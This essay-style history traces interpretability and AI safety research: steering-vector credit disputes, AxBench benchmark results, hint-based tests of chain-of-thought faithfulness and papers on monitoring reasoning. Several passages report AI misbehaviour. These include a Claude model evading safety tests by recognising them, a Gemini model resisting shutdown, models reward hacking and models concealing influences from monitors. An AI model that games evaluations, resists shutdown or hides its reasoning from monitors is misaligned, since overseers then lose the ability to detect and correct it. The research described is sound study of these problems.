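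### Joint papers and a change of direction since 2025

The two communities now publish together, at least on overviews of the field. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, alignment nonprofits such as Apollo Research and FAR, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. Its co-authors include Nanda, Atticus Geiger, who belonged to one of the two groups that introduced patching to neural networks, and David Bau, who co-wrote the paper that popularized the method.

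The two communities' venues have also moved closer together. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* cites entries in a 2025 BlackboxNLP competition, based on a mechanistic interpretability benchmark, in which teams tried to find circuits. A year earlier, Nanda's team had published Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open models, at BlackboxNLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe had written for that same meeting that such researchers rarely came. These few examples don't show regular attendance, but there were hardly any like them before 2023.

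Google DeepMind's change of direction then put the term itself in doubt. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up its goal of near-complete reverse engineering of networks. The team would instead work on problems that matter for the safe arrival of human-level AI and measure its progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, on 1 December 2025. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda at length, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead.

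Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly tracking the two quantities in the training objective, which are how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations and how few features it uses. These improved, but the team couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. Results on practical tests were often disappointing. The team had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. The team therefore reduced its work on autoencoders but didn't call them useless, because they were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about.

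A case from Anthropic influenced the team's thinking. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's group subtracted a pattern of activations linked to that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not provide a better pattern than the simple steering method.

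In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team says that its new approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter. When the team investigated why a Gemini model resisted being shut down, it read the model's written reasoning and changed the prompt, and never needed to look inside the network. The team also thanks people on both sides of the old divide, including Bau and the Stanford linguist Chris Potts, and credits several of them with making the same points earlier.

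Not everyone saw this as a gracious change of mind. A comment below the essay is evidently by Dan Hendrycks, since the writer recalls deciding to leave interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Hendrycks says he had doubted the approach for years, calls its outcome foreseeable and blames a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. He is criticising the alignment community's judgement about what to fund and admire, and university researchers had no part in that quarrel.

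The sharpest disagreement in the field is now about how ambitious its goals should be. Barez and colleagues contrast the DeepMind team's approach with that of researchers who still want a complete causal account of what models compute, even at great expense. People with alignment backgrounds hold both positions, so the "academic" and "alignment-community" labels don't predict which side a researcher will take.

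The survey's author list is a sign of the change. It includes Saphra, the computational linguist Hassan Sajjad and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, along with Belinda Li, who lists both MIT and Anthropic as affiliations. Barez and colleagues write that scattered research communities increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". They also include work from long before Olah coined the term in its history, such as studies of neural networks from 1986 and 1991. They are unusually candid that this history is constructed in retrospect, describing it as written "from today's perspective". The researchers of 1986 weren't doing mechanistic interpretability, but students who start from this survey will learn about them.

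## Activation steering: the same researcher on both sides of credit disputes

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding numbers to its activations while it runs. It led to two public disputes over credit in 2023, both involving Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. In May he told a group of alignment researchers on LessWrong that they had paid too little attention to academic work. In October Yonatan Belinkov made much the same complaint about a paper Hendrycks had co-written.

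### How steering works

Alex Turner and colleagues introduced their version in a LessWrong post in May 2023, using GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 48 layers. The method has four steps:

1. The researcher writes two prompts that differ in one respect.
2. The model processes each prompt, and the researcher saves its activations at one chosen layer.
3. The researcher subtracts one set of activations from the other and multiplies the difference by a chosen strength. The result is called a steering vector.
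4. Whenever the model processes a new text, the researcher adds the steering vector to the activations at the same layer.

$$a' = a + c\,(a^{+} - a^{-})$$

Here *a* stands for the model's activations on the new text, *a⁺* and *a⁻* for the saved activations from the two prompts, and *c* for the strength.

To make the model talk about weddings, Turner's team subtracted its layer 20 activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly" and multiplied the difference by a strength of 4. The model has 1,600 activations per word fragment at each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the first prompt gives (3, 1) and the second gives (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1) and the steering vector is (8, −4). If the new text gives (5, 6), adding the steering vector sends (13, 2) to the remaining layers.

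The team then had the model continue the words "I went up to my friend and said". Without steering, one continuation was about going to see a film. With steering, one continuation mentioned an episode of a wedding programme and another mentioned a book full of weddings. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the model returns to normal as soon as the researcher stops adding the vector.

For many of its examples, the team picked the best of three attempts, which makes the method look better than it is. The team also reported that adding the activations for "Love" without subtracting those for "Hate" produced rather unloving text, and that an hour of searching turned up no vector that made the model write in French. Better evidence comes from a measurement showing that adding a wedding vector improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings without worsening them on unrelated sentences.

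### The same arithmetic on weights

In December 2022, Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had posted a paper called "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic". They fine-tuned a model on a task, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and called the difference a task vector:

$$\theta' = \theta + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta)$$

*θ* stands for the original weights and *λ* for the strength. Adding a task vector gives a model an ability, and subtracting one can remove it. Turner suggested that researchers might train a model to be less honest and then subtract the resulting task vector, which could work when training for honesty directly doesn't.

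The two formulas have the same form, but a steering vector takes far less compute than a task vector because it requires running the model on two short prompts rather than fine-tuning it on many examples.

Turner's team cited several other precursors. Researchers had been adding and subtracting word vectors since 2013, finding, for example, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". By 2016, others were adding a "smile" vector inside image generators to make faces smile. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues steered a language model with vectors found by optimisation, adjusting each one step by step until the model produced the text they wanted. Turner's team had itself steered a small maze-solving network, making it ignore the cheese it had learned to look for.

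The post therefore made the fairly narrow claim that the team was the first to steer a language model by adding activation vectors found without optimisation. But it also described the method as "a new way of interacting with LLMs", and this broader wording caused much of the dispute.

### The argument on LessWrong

Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, asked whether such posts could have more thorough related-work sections, since machine learning papers usually discuss at least ten earlier works. He had looked for the task arithmetic paper, assumed it was missing, and eventually found it mentioned in one sentence of a footnote.

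Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, counted about ten related works and called the standard arbitrary. Hendrycks had misread the post because an odd formatting break made the related-work section seem to end after two works. He accepted the correction but kept his main objection. He thought that if the post differed from task arithmetic by changing activations rather than weights, it should explain why that mattered and preferably test it.

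Hendrycks then criticised the forum. One member had called the post "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen". Schmidt was not motivated by existential risk, and Hendrycks asked whether that motive was necessary if Schmidt's team had already had a similar idea. He also asked how well, in that case, the community could notice progress that nobody had posted on the Alignment Forum.

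One commenter argued that steering needed so much less data and computing that it was really a different method. Hendrycks asked whether using less data and computing reduced performance, and the commenter agreed that a direct comparison, for example on reducing toxic text, would be sensible. The member who had praised the post preferred working with activations because a future system's dangerous thinking might be far removed from its weights. Hendrycks, who wanted both kinds of method, answered that a hidden tendency might be easier to find in the weights because it could be inactive most of the time.

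Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the Berkeley lab where Hendrycks did his doctorate, joined the discussion as jsteinhardt. He had complained before that forum posts about AI rarely cited earlier work. Without citations, he couldn't tell whether a writer had a new idea, was explaining a known one better or was unknowingly repeating it, so he usually stopped reading. This time he wrote that he couldn't tell whether steering was basically the same as Schmidt's method. He thought LessWrong should worry that only Hendrycks had raised the point, because other experts had given up on the forum.

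Turner replied that the two methods were very different because his did not modify the weights or need fine-tuning. He noted that the related-work appendix cited 14 papers, some of them originally in footnotes, and said he had written it with Steinhardt's earlier criticism of forum posts in mind. He had also discussed task arithmetic in an earlier post about the maze network, where he called the two techniques complementary and both useful for alignment. The charge that the community had overlooked the paper was therefore unfair to Turner, though it may have been fair to some of the forum's readers.

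jsteinhardt then spent about an hour on a longer and friendlier answer. He called the post far more thorough than almost anything else on the site and said he had meant his criticism for the moderators. But he saw the whole literature as variations on one idea. A researcher finds a direction, by training or by averaging, and uses it to modify either activations or weights, in a model of images or of language. He concluded that Turner's team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use it cared about. Turner thanked him and expected the comment to improve both the post and the coming paper.

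One of Steinhardt's reasons was that simple averaging is roughly equivalent to one step of training. The two match exactly in a simple case. Suppose a probe for texts about weddings starts with all its weights at zero, so it gives every text a probability of 50%. The first training step moves the weights towards the activations of each wedding text and away from those of each non-wedding text, with every text counting equally. If there are as many wedding texts as non-wedding texts, the probe then points in the direction of the average wedding activation minus the average non-wedding activation. Further training can change this direction, so the argument doesn't show that averaging and full training give equally good results.

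The paper version, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, appeared in August. Its abstract credits the steering vector to Subramani and colleagues, and its table of earlier methods uses much the same scheme as Steinhardt's. Two of its seven authors were independent researchers, and the others listed affiliations with MIRI, the University of Bristol, Arb Research, MATS and Anthropic.

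### "Representation Engineering" and Belinkov's complaint

In October 2023, Zou and colleagues, with Hendrycks as last author, published their own methods for reading and steering a model's internal states. In their basic technique, linear artificial tomography, they give the model many texts and ask, for example, how much honesty each contains. They then find the direction along which the differences between pairs of activations vary most. That direction can serve as a detector or a steering vector.

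They also trained small additions to the weights to reproduce the effect of steering, so their methods changed weights as well as activations. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, their methods raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

Zou and colleagues credit Turner's team with proposing the difference vectors and cite four of its blog posts, which is unusual for an academic paper. However, in the related-work section of their first version, they do not mention the 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues or task arithmetic, the work Hendrycks had searched for in Turner's post.

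Belinkov addressed his complaint to Zou and Hendrycks by name. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the work that Zou and Hendrycks had failed to engage with included direct precedents and improved baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe also see clear traces of word-vector arithmetic in both task vectors and steering vectors, which would mean that Schmidt's team and Turner's both built on an idea that language researchers had explored a decade earlier.

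Hendrycks already ran the Center for AI Safety when he criticised Turner's post, and most of his co-authors on the October paper had university affiliations, so he had not moved from a university to the alignment community between May and October. He knew the machine learning literature well, which made him an insider compared with many LessWrong readers. Belinkov's objection came from the language research community. Both disputes were about unfamiliarity with a particular literature, and an academic affiliation doesn't guarantee familiarity with every literature.

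### Which claims of novelty hold up

In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers. They name work by Turner's team and by a group led by Kenneth Li as the early work on activation steering. But they also cite 2022 experiments by Subramani and colleagues, including a comparison of steering at the first word only with steering throughout the text. Turner's narrow claim, to have been the first to steer language models without optimisation, is plausible. Steinhardt suspected that someone had modified activations to control language models before, but he gave no example that avoided optimisation. The broader claim that steering was a new way of interacting with language models is hard to defend given the 2022 paper.

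Published comparisons also mostly support Turner's preference for simple arithmetic. Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared ways of turning two sets of activations into a direction. In six of them, subtracting one set's average from the other's worked best.

They support Steinhardt on weights and activations, at least in part. In one kind of layer, adding a steering vector to the activations at every word has the same effect as adding it to the bias, a set of weights that the layer adds to its output. Turner's team added its vectors only at the start of the text, and changing the bias can't reproduce that because the layer adds the same bias at every word. In 2025, two years after Hendrycks had asked for an experiment, it was still an open question whether changing weights or activations works better.

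Hendrycks's group did succeed in naming the field. In their survey, Wehner and colleagues call all of this work representation engineering because they wanted a term that also covers changes to weights, although they note that others call it activation engineering or activation steering. They therefore classify Turner's earlier method under a name that Hendrycks's group introduced months later.

The older community also accepted steering quickly. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which Turner co-authored, replaced Turner's single pair of prompts with an average over many examples of a behaviour. It received an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 ACL conference, the main meeting of the research community that Belinkov thought Hendrycks had neglected.

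### AxBench

Most of the evidence in Wehner and colleagues' 2025 survey comes from researchers testing their own methods. The survey finds that nearly all published attempts succeed, including 17 of 18 for truthfulness, but Wehner and colleagues warn that researchers are less likely to publish failures. The comparisons they collected suggest that steering often works better than prompting (asking the model for what one wants).

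In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods from both communities on the same tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. Seven of the eight researchers worked in Stanford's computer science department. Open Philanthropy partly funded the work, and the researchers thank Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for suggestions in the acknowledgements.

They chose 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. They then used each method to make two of Google's open Gemma models bring a concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

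The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. The score therefore penalises a steering vector that makes the model mention the bridge constantly but ignore the question.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over two layers in each of the two models.

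| Method | Where it comes from | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ordinary practice | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1 | The AxBench team | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Closest to Turner's method | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Both communities | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Zou and colleagues | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | University language research | 0.098 | 0.940 |
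| Supervised steering vector | Similar in approach to the 2022 vectors | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Fine-tuning methods also fell short of prompting, scoring between 0.615 and 0.741 on steering. Among the steering methods, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to do both tasks, came closest to them. It was nearly as good as prompting in the smaller Gemma model but far behind in the larger one, where prompting did much better.

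The results also show that Steinhardt's variations on one idea behave quite differently. A probe detects concepts as well as a difference in means but is less than half as good at steering. One likely reason is that the model may not use the direction the probe finds. But a trained direction can also steer much better than a difference in means, as ReFT-r1 does.

Zou and colleagues presented their methods as an improvement on earlier work, but in AxBench their basic technique scored below the difference in means on both tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because their technique doesn't need labelled examples, while the difference in means uses labels for every text. They also designed it for traits such as honesty, and most of AxBench's concepts are topics. A prompt can easily get a model to mention a bridge, but it may be much less effective against a model that is hiding something,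 which is the case safety researchers care about most.

Other features of the test favour particular methods. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1. They took the test's concepts from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas, and they acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the autoencoders' low scores. A later paper claimed in response that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

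One of AxBench's co-authors responded to that paper in June 2026 with a rap song in which supporters of sparse autoencoders and supporters of causal methods insult each other. The annotated lyrics, *Methodological disaster zone*, associate sparse autoencoders with LessWrong. In the notes, the co-author maintains that no method that works inside the model beats prompting at the basic version of the task. The co-author also defends benchmarks, arguing that they help unfashionable ideas get a hearing and that without them popular groups receive attention whatever they do.

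Hendrycks had made a similar case to Turner in 2023, when he asked for experiments as well as citations. AxBench provides many of those experiments but omits task arithmetic, the method he wanted Turner's team to compare with its own.

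## Testing whether written reasoning is faithful: authors with university and lab posts at once

Patching, sparse autoencoders and steering all require access to a model's activations. But many language models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer a hard question, and anyone can read this "chain of thought". If it reflects how the model reached its answer, a person could look for bad motives by reading it. But it may be a convincing story that has little to do with what produced the answer.

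The best-known test of whether written reasoning is faithful adds a hint to the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Two of its developers, Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, worked for New York University (NYU) and the frontier lab Anthropic at the same time.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The test relies on an idea from university research on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be one without the other. Their worst case is a judge who uses a program to predict whether a defendant will reoffend and trusts a plausible explanation that doesn't match how the program reached its prediction.

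They argue that people can't test faithfulness by judging how good an explanation seems, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation that helps people make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. In an invented example, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would learn to distrust the model when the system highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning.

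Jacovi and Goldberg describe one alternative, which is to ask whether a person who has read the explanation can predict the model's decisions. They also criticise declaring a method unfaithful because of a counterexample. Every explanation simplifies, so a counterexample nearly always exists. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

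### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman (2023) applied this idea to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used multiple-choice questions and three kinds of hint. In one, the prompt began with example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)", and the models wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" for a new question. In another, the user suggested that an answer was correct. The models changed their reasoning to fit the hint and didn't mention its influence.

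All four researchers also worked on a follow-up by Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, which extended the test to nine kinds of hint. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher asks a question and has the model reason before answering.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
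3. The researcher compares how often the model gives that wrong answer with and without the hint.
4. Where the model followed the hint, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions it.

One example question was about how an oil spill affects the nutrients available to plants. Without a hint, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills usually reduce the nutrients, which supported option A. With a hint towards option B, it reasoned that the oil can break down and leave more nutrients overall. Both arguments sound reasonable, but someone who read only the second would expect the model to say the same about oil spills next time, and would be wrong if the hint were removed.

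Chua and colleagues measure the effect with a biased reasoning rate:

$$\text{rate} = P(\text{hinted wrong answer} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{no hint})$$

Suppose a model picks the wrong answer on 15 of 100 questions without a hint and on 38 with one. The rate is the difference, 23 percentage points, because models sometimes pick that answer by accident.

The rate alone doesn't show that the reasoning is unfaithful, since a model could follow a hint and admit it. Chua and colleagues therefore read 1,040 answers that agreed with a hint. For most kinds of hint, they found no answers that mentioned it. GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggestion in 4% of cases and an argument planted in the prompt in 4%.

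They then tried to reduce the problem by training. They collected GPT-3.5's reasoning on ordinary questions, added hints to the questions, and trained the model to give its original reasoning despite the hints. They didn't need correct answers for this training. All the training hints were suggestions from a user, so they used other kinds of hints to test whether the effect would spread. A control model received the same amount of training without hints.

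| Hint | Original GPT-3.5 | Control | Trained to ignore hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| An earlier example has the wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks the correct answers in the examples and a wrong one in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Average of the eight kinds not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

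The figures are biased reasoning rates in percentage points, and the test questions came from sets that the researchers hadn't used in training. The effect spread, but hardly at all to planted arguments. Chua and colleagues suggest that a model copies the faulty steps in an argument it is given, whereas most other hints pull it towards an answer.

The training reduced errors that a human checker would struggle to find. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions that Dan Hendrycks helped create, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the answer. After the training, 15.1% did.

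However, the trained model was no more likely to disclose what influenced it, and in the cases that Chua and colleagues read, it never mentioned a user's suggestion. Its reasoning became more faithful by their definition because hidden influences affected it less, which helps people who want reliable answers. But someone trying to catch a model with bad intentions needs its reasoning to reveal them, and this experiment doesn't show that training can achieve that.

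### Two employers at once

On the 2024 paper, Bowman and Perez both list NYU and Anthropic, Bowman with NYU first and Perez with Anthropic first. Julian Michael and Miles Turpin list only NYU. Of the other three, James Chua was independent, Edward Rees listed the company Speechmatics and the nonprofit Apollo Research, and Hunar Batra was at Oxford.

By July 2025, Bowman and Perez were both listed under Anthropic alone in a paper on monitoring chains of thought, which Perez co-wrote and Bowman endorsed. Michael, another author, had moved to the company Scale AI. Bowman's and Perez's university and lab posts therefore overlapped in 2024, but printed affiliations don't give exact job dates, and researchers don't always list every employer.

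In earlier cases, someone usually left one institution and took a method to the next, so a label based on employer was at least possible. Bowman and Perez held posts at both institutions when they wrote the 2024 paper. Splitting each person's credit evenly between the two wouldn't show where the idea came from.

The paper's content doesn't tie it more closely to one employer than the other. Chua and colleagues take their definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg and other language researchers, and they give both safety and fairness as reasons for checking a model's reasoning. They retrained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so this experiment didn't need access to Anthropic's models or private data. Anthropic may have contributed salaries, colleagues or the choice of question, but the paper doesn't separate its contributions from NYU's.

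There is also no sign in the 2024 paper that the researchers saw themselves as choosing between two communities. Holding two posts doesn't seem to have been new by then. In Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper, Yoav Goldberg listed both Bar-Ilan University and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

### Reasoning models and disputed rates

Newer reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025, some hoped that this made their reasoning more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that they mentioned planted cues significantly more often than other models, even after allowing for false positives. The suggested explanation was that training rewards these models under fixed rules, but companies had published too little about their training to confirm this.

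Anthropic ran its own follow-up on reasoning models that year, in which DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 39% of the time. A 2026 replication, *Lie to Me*, found a rate of 74.8% for the same model. The replication used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek-R1 may have changed in the meantime.

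The two rates differ by almost 36 points, so neither is much use as a general measure of the model's honesty. Omissions were common in both studies. Even at the higher rate, the model did not mention the influence in about one in four of the answers it affected, which is a poor record for a safety check that relies on such mentions.

A more basic objection is that leaving out a hint doesn't make the whole explanation unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports other tests of the same kind of reasoning. One test, *Filler Tokens*, checks whether the written reasoning matters to the answer or whether meaningless text would work as well. Up to 72% of the chains that failed the hint test with the black-square hint counted as faithful on this test. In the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, the written reasoning appeared to reduce the influence of one kind of hint.

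The objection is right about explanations in general. A student might look at a neighbour's answer and then work through the problem properly, and the working would be real even if the student never mentioned the neighbour. For safety, though, the omitted part may be what matters, because a chain of thought can help a model pursue a harmful goal without stating that goal.

### The 2025 paper on monitoring

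In July 2025, 41 researchers wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that a chain of thought doesn't have to represent a model's reasoning completely to be worth reading. It only has to reveal enough for a monitor, an automated system that reads the reasoning, to flag suspicious behaviour so that someone can review or block the action.

They give two reasons why this might work. The first is that a model may need to write its reasoning down. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word fragment, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. People can usually understand these notes because language models learn from human writing. Sophisticated sabotage would probably take a lot of planning, so some of the planning should appear in the text.

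The second reason is that models often write down their reasoning out of habit, even when they could manage without it. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. This habit is weaker protection than the limits of the architecture, because it can change while those limits remain.

Korbak and colleagues point out that existing tests of faithfulness mostly use simple questions and don't distinguish reasoning a model needs to write down from reasoning it writes down out of habit. In the planted-hint test, for example, a model can follow a user's suggestion without any long calculation, so its failure to mention the suggestion is weak evidence of what it would have to write during a complicated attack. The failure is still a reason to be cautious about relying on a model's habit of writing down its reasoning.

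They acknowledge that the written part of the reasoning could look innocent while the incriminating part stays in the activations. Some serious harms may also need little reasoning. And the opportunity may not last. They were concerned about several changes in how companies build models:

- Much more reinforcement learning that rewards only results could cause the text to drift away from ordinary language.
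- Rewarding reasoning for looking good could make it a less accurate record.
- New architectures might let models reason at length without words.

Korbak and colleagues asked companies to develop tests of monitorability, publish the results with their models, and consider those results when deciding what to train and release. They didn't recommend showing the reasoning to the public. If it were public, users could report problems, but companies might then train their models to avoid embarrassing reasoning, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

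They also thought a company might reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so greatly improved the model's behaviour and made it only slightly harder to monitor.

The affiliations printed on the paper divide as follows:

| Kind of institution | Authors |
|---|---|
| Companies | 26: Google DeepMind 11, OpenAI 6, Anthropic 5, and one each from Amazon, Magic, Meta and Scale AI |
| Nonprofits only | 7 |
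| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | 6 |
| Nonprofit and university | 1: Owain Evans, Truthful AI and Berkeley |
| University | 1: Yoshua Bengio, Montreal |

Only two of the 41 authors list a university. That count is a poor guide to where their ideas came from, because several had done well-known work elsewhere. Anca Dragan, listed under Google DeepMind, was at Berkeley when she co-wrote the CIRL paper, and Rohin Shah had been a student there. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, was by then at the UK institute. The list also includes Hendrycks and Neel Nanda, who had disagreed about interpretability but could agree on this.

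### Findings from late 2026

OpenAI's assessment of its own models changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI described their reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this might not last.

By September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the argument had co-written the 2025 paper. One of them was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had joined in asking developers to report such changes.

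Pachocki also advised on an OpenAI study published in November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how much they can control the content of their written reasoning. They found that better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning.

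Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This is more serious than a flaw that a company could train away, because it comes partly from the same improvements that make models more capable. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper, also worked on the study. He had moved from the UK institute to OpenAI, which he has since left.

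In December, the institute reported a similar trend from its own tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Joseph Bloom, one of the 2025 authors, also worked on this report. The agreement with OpenAI is useful evidence because the institute is outside the companies whose models it tests, though the two groups share people and ideas.

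Monitors can also read a model's actions, and companies commonly use one AI to review another's actions and reasoning together, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Monitoring would therefore continue without readable reasoning, but with less evidence.

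## Five labelling rules applied to the same six papers

People can agree on who made a technique, where its creators worked and what they borrowed, and still label it differently, because they rarely say which of these facts decides the label. This section sorts six papers by five explicit rules to show how much the label depends on the rule. The papers are the 2017 paper on human preferences, the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the 2018 Outlier Exposure paper, Anthropic's 2021 framework for transformer circuits, the 2023 paper on activation addition, and the 2023 paper in which Turpin and colleagues planted hints in questions.

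### The rules

1. Printed affiliation. Each paper is worth one unit of credit. The authors share it equally, and each author's share is divided equally among the institutions that author lists. This is called fractional counting. The kind of institution with the largest total gives the paper its label.
2. Entry route. The label depends on the network through which the lead author came into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe use this rule to tell the mechanistic interpretability community from language researchers with close ties to the ACL. For other fields, "alignment" means that the lead author came in through the alignment community, and "academic" means a university field.
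3. Stated motive. The label depends on the reason the paper itself gives, whatever its authors said elsewhere. "Alignment" means a worry that AI systems will act against people's wishes or interests. "Academic" means a reason that any machine learning researcher might give.
4. Subject matter. The label depends on what the experiments or proofs are about. "Alignment" means a problem that the alignment community framed, and "academic" means one that a university field already studied.
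5. Ancestry. The label depends on where the earlier works that contain the main parts of the method came from.

Rules 2 to 5 can give the answer "both".

### Fractional counting on one paper

For a paper with *n* authors, the share of an institution *I* is

$$s_I = \sum_{a=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{m_{a,I}}{k_a}$$

Here *k_a* is the number of institutions that author *a* lists, and *m* is 1 if *I* is one of them and 0 otherwise. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* has seven authors who list one institution each, so each author gets 1/7 of the credit (14.3%).

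| Listed as | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Alexander Turner, David Udell | 28.6% |
| MIRI | Lisa Thiergart | 14.3% |
| MATS | Ulisse Mini | 14.3% |
| Arb Research, a consultancy | Juan Vazquez | 14.3% |
| University of Bristol | Gavin Leech | 14.3% |
| Anthropic | Monte MacDiarmid | 14.3% |

MIRI and MATS are alignment organisations, so they give the alignment community 28.6%, the same share as the independent researchers. The rule therefore doesn't give this paper a clear label. The two independents could also be counted as part of the alignment community, since the team first published the method on LessWrong. That would raise the community's share to 57.1%, but it would rely on more than printed affiliation.

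An author with two employers splits one share equally between them. The 2024 follow-up to the planted-hint paper also has seven authors, so each share is 1/7. Bowman and Perez each list NYU and Anthropic, so each adds 1/14 to each institution's total. Two other authors list only NYU. NYU's total is 1/7 + 1/7 + 1/14 + 1/14 = 3/7, or 43%, and Anthropic's is 1/14 + 1/14 = 1/7, or 14%.

### Six papers by five rules

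A question mark stands where the evidence doesn't settle the answer.

| Paper | Printed affiliation | Lead author's entry route | Stated motive | Subject matter | Ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (2017) | Frontier labs 83%, none listed 17% | Both | Both | Both | Academic |
| CIRL (2016) | University 100% | Academic | Alignment | Alignment | Academic |
| Outlier Exposure (2018) | University 100% | Both | Academic | Academic | Academic |
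| Transformer circuits (2021) | Frontier lab 100% | ? | Alignment | Both | Academic and frontier lab |
| Activation addition (2023) | Alignment organisations 29%, independent 29%, others 43% | Alignment | Academic | Academic | Mostly academic |
| Planted hints (2023) | ? | ? | ? | Both | Academic and frontier lab |

Outlier Exposure comes closest to getting the same label under all five rules. CIRL is academic under three rules and alignment work under two. Activation addition started on LessWrong, and critics there treated it as a typical product of the forum, but it is clearly alignment work under only one rule.

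Three of the four question marks are for the planted-hint paper. The affiliations in its 2024 follow-up can't resolve the first, because researchers can change jobs or add second posts within a year. Its authors' later reasons for studying written reasoning also can't replace the reason they gave in 2023. The other question mark, for the 2021 paper, comes from a weakness in the entry-route rule.

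### What affiliations leave out

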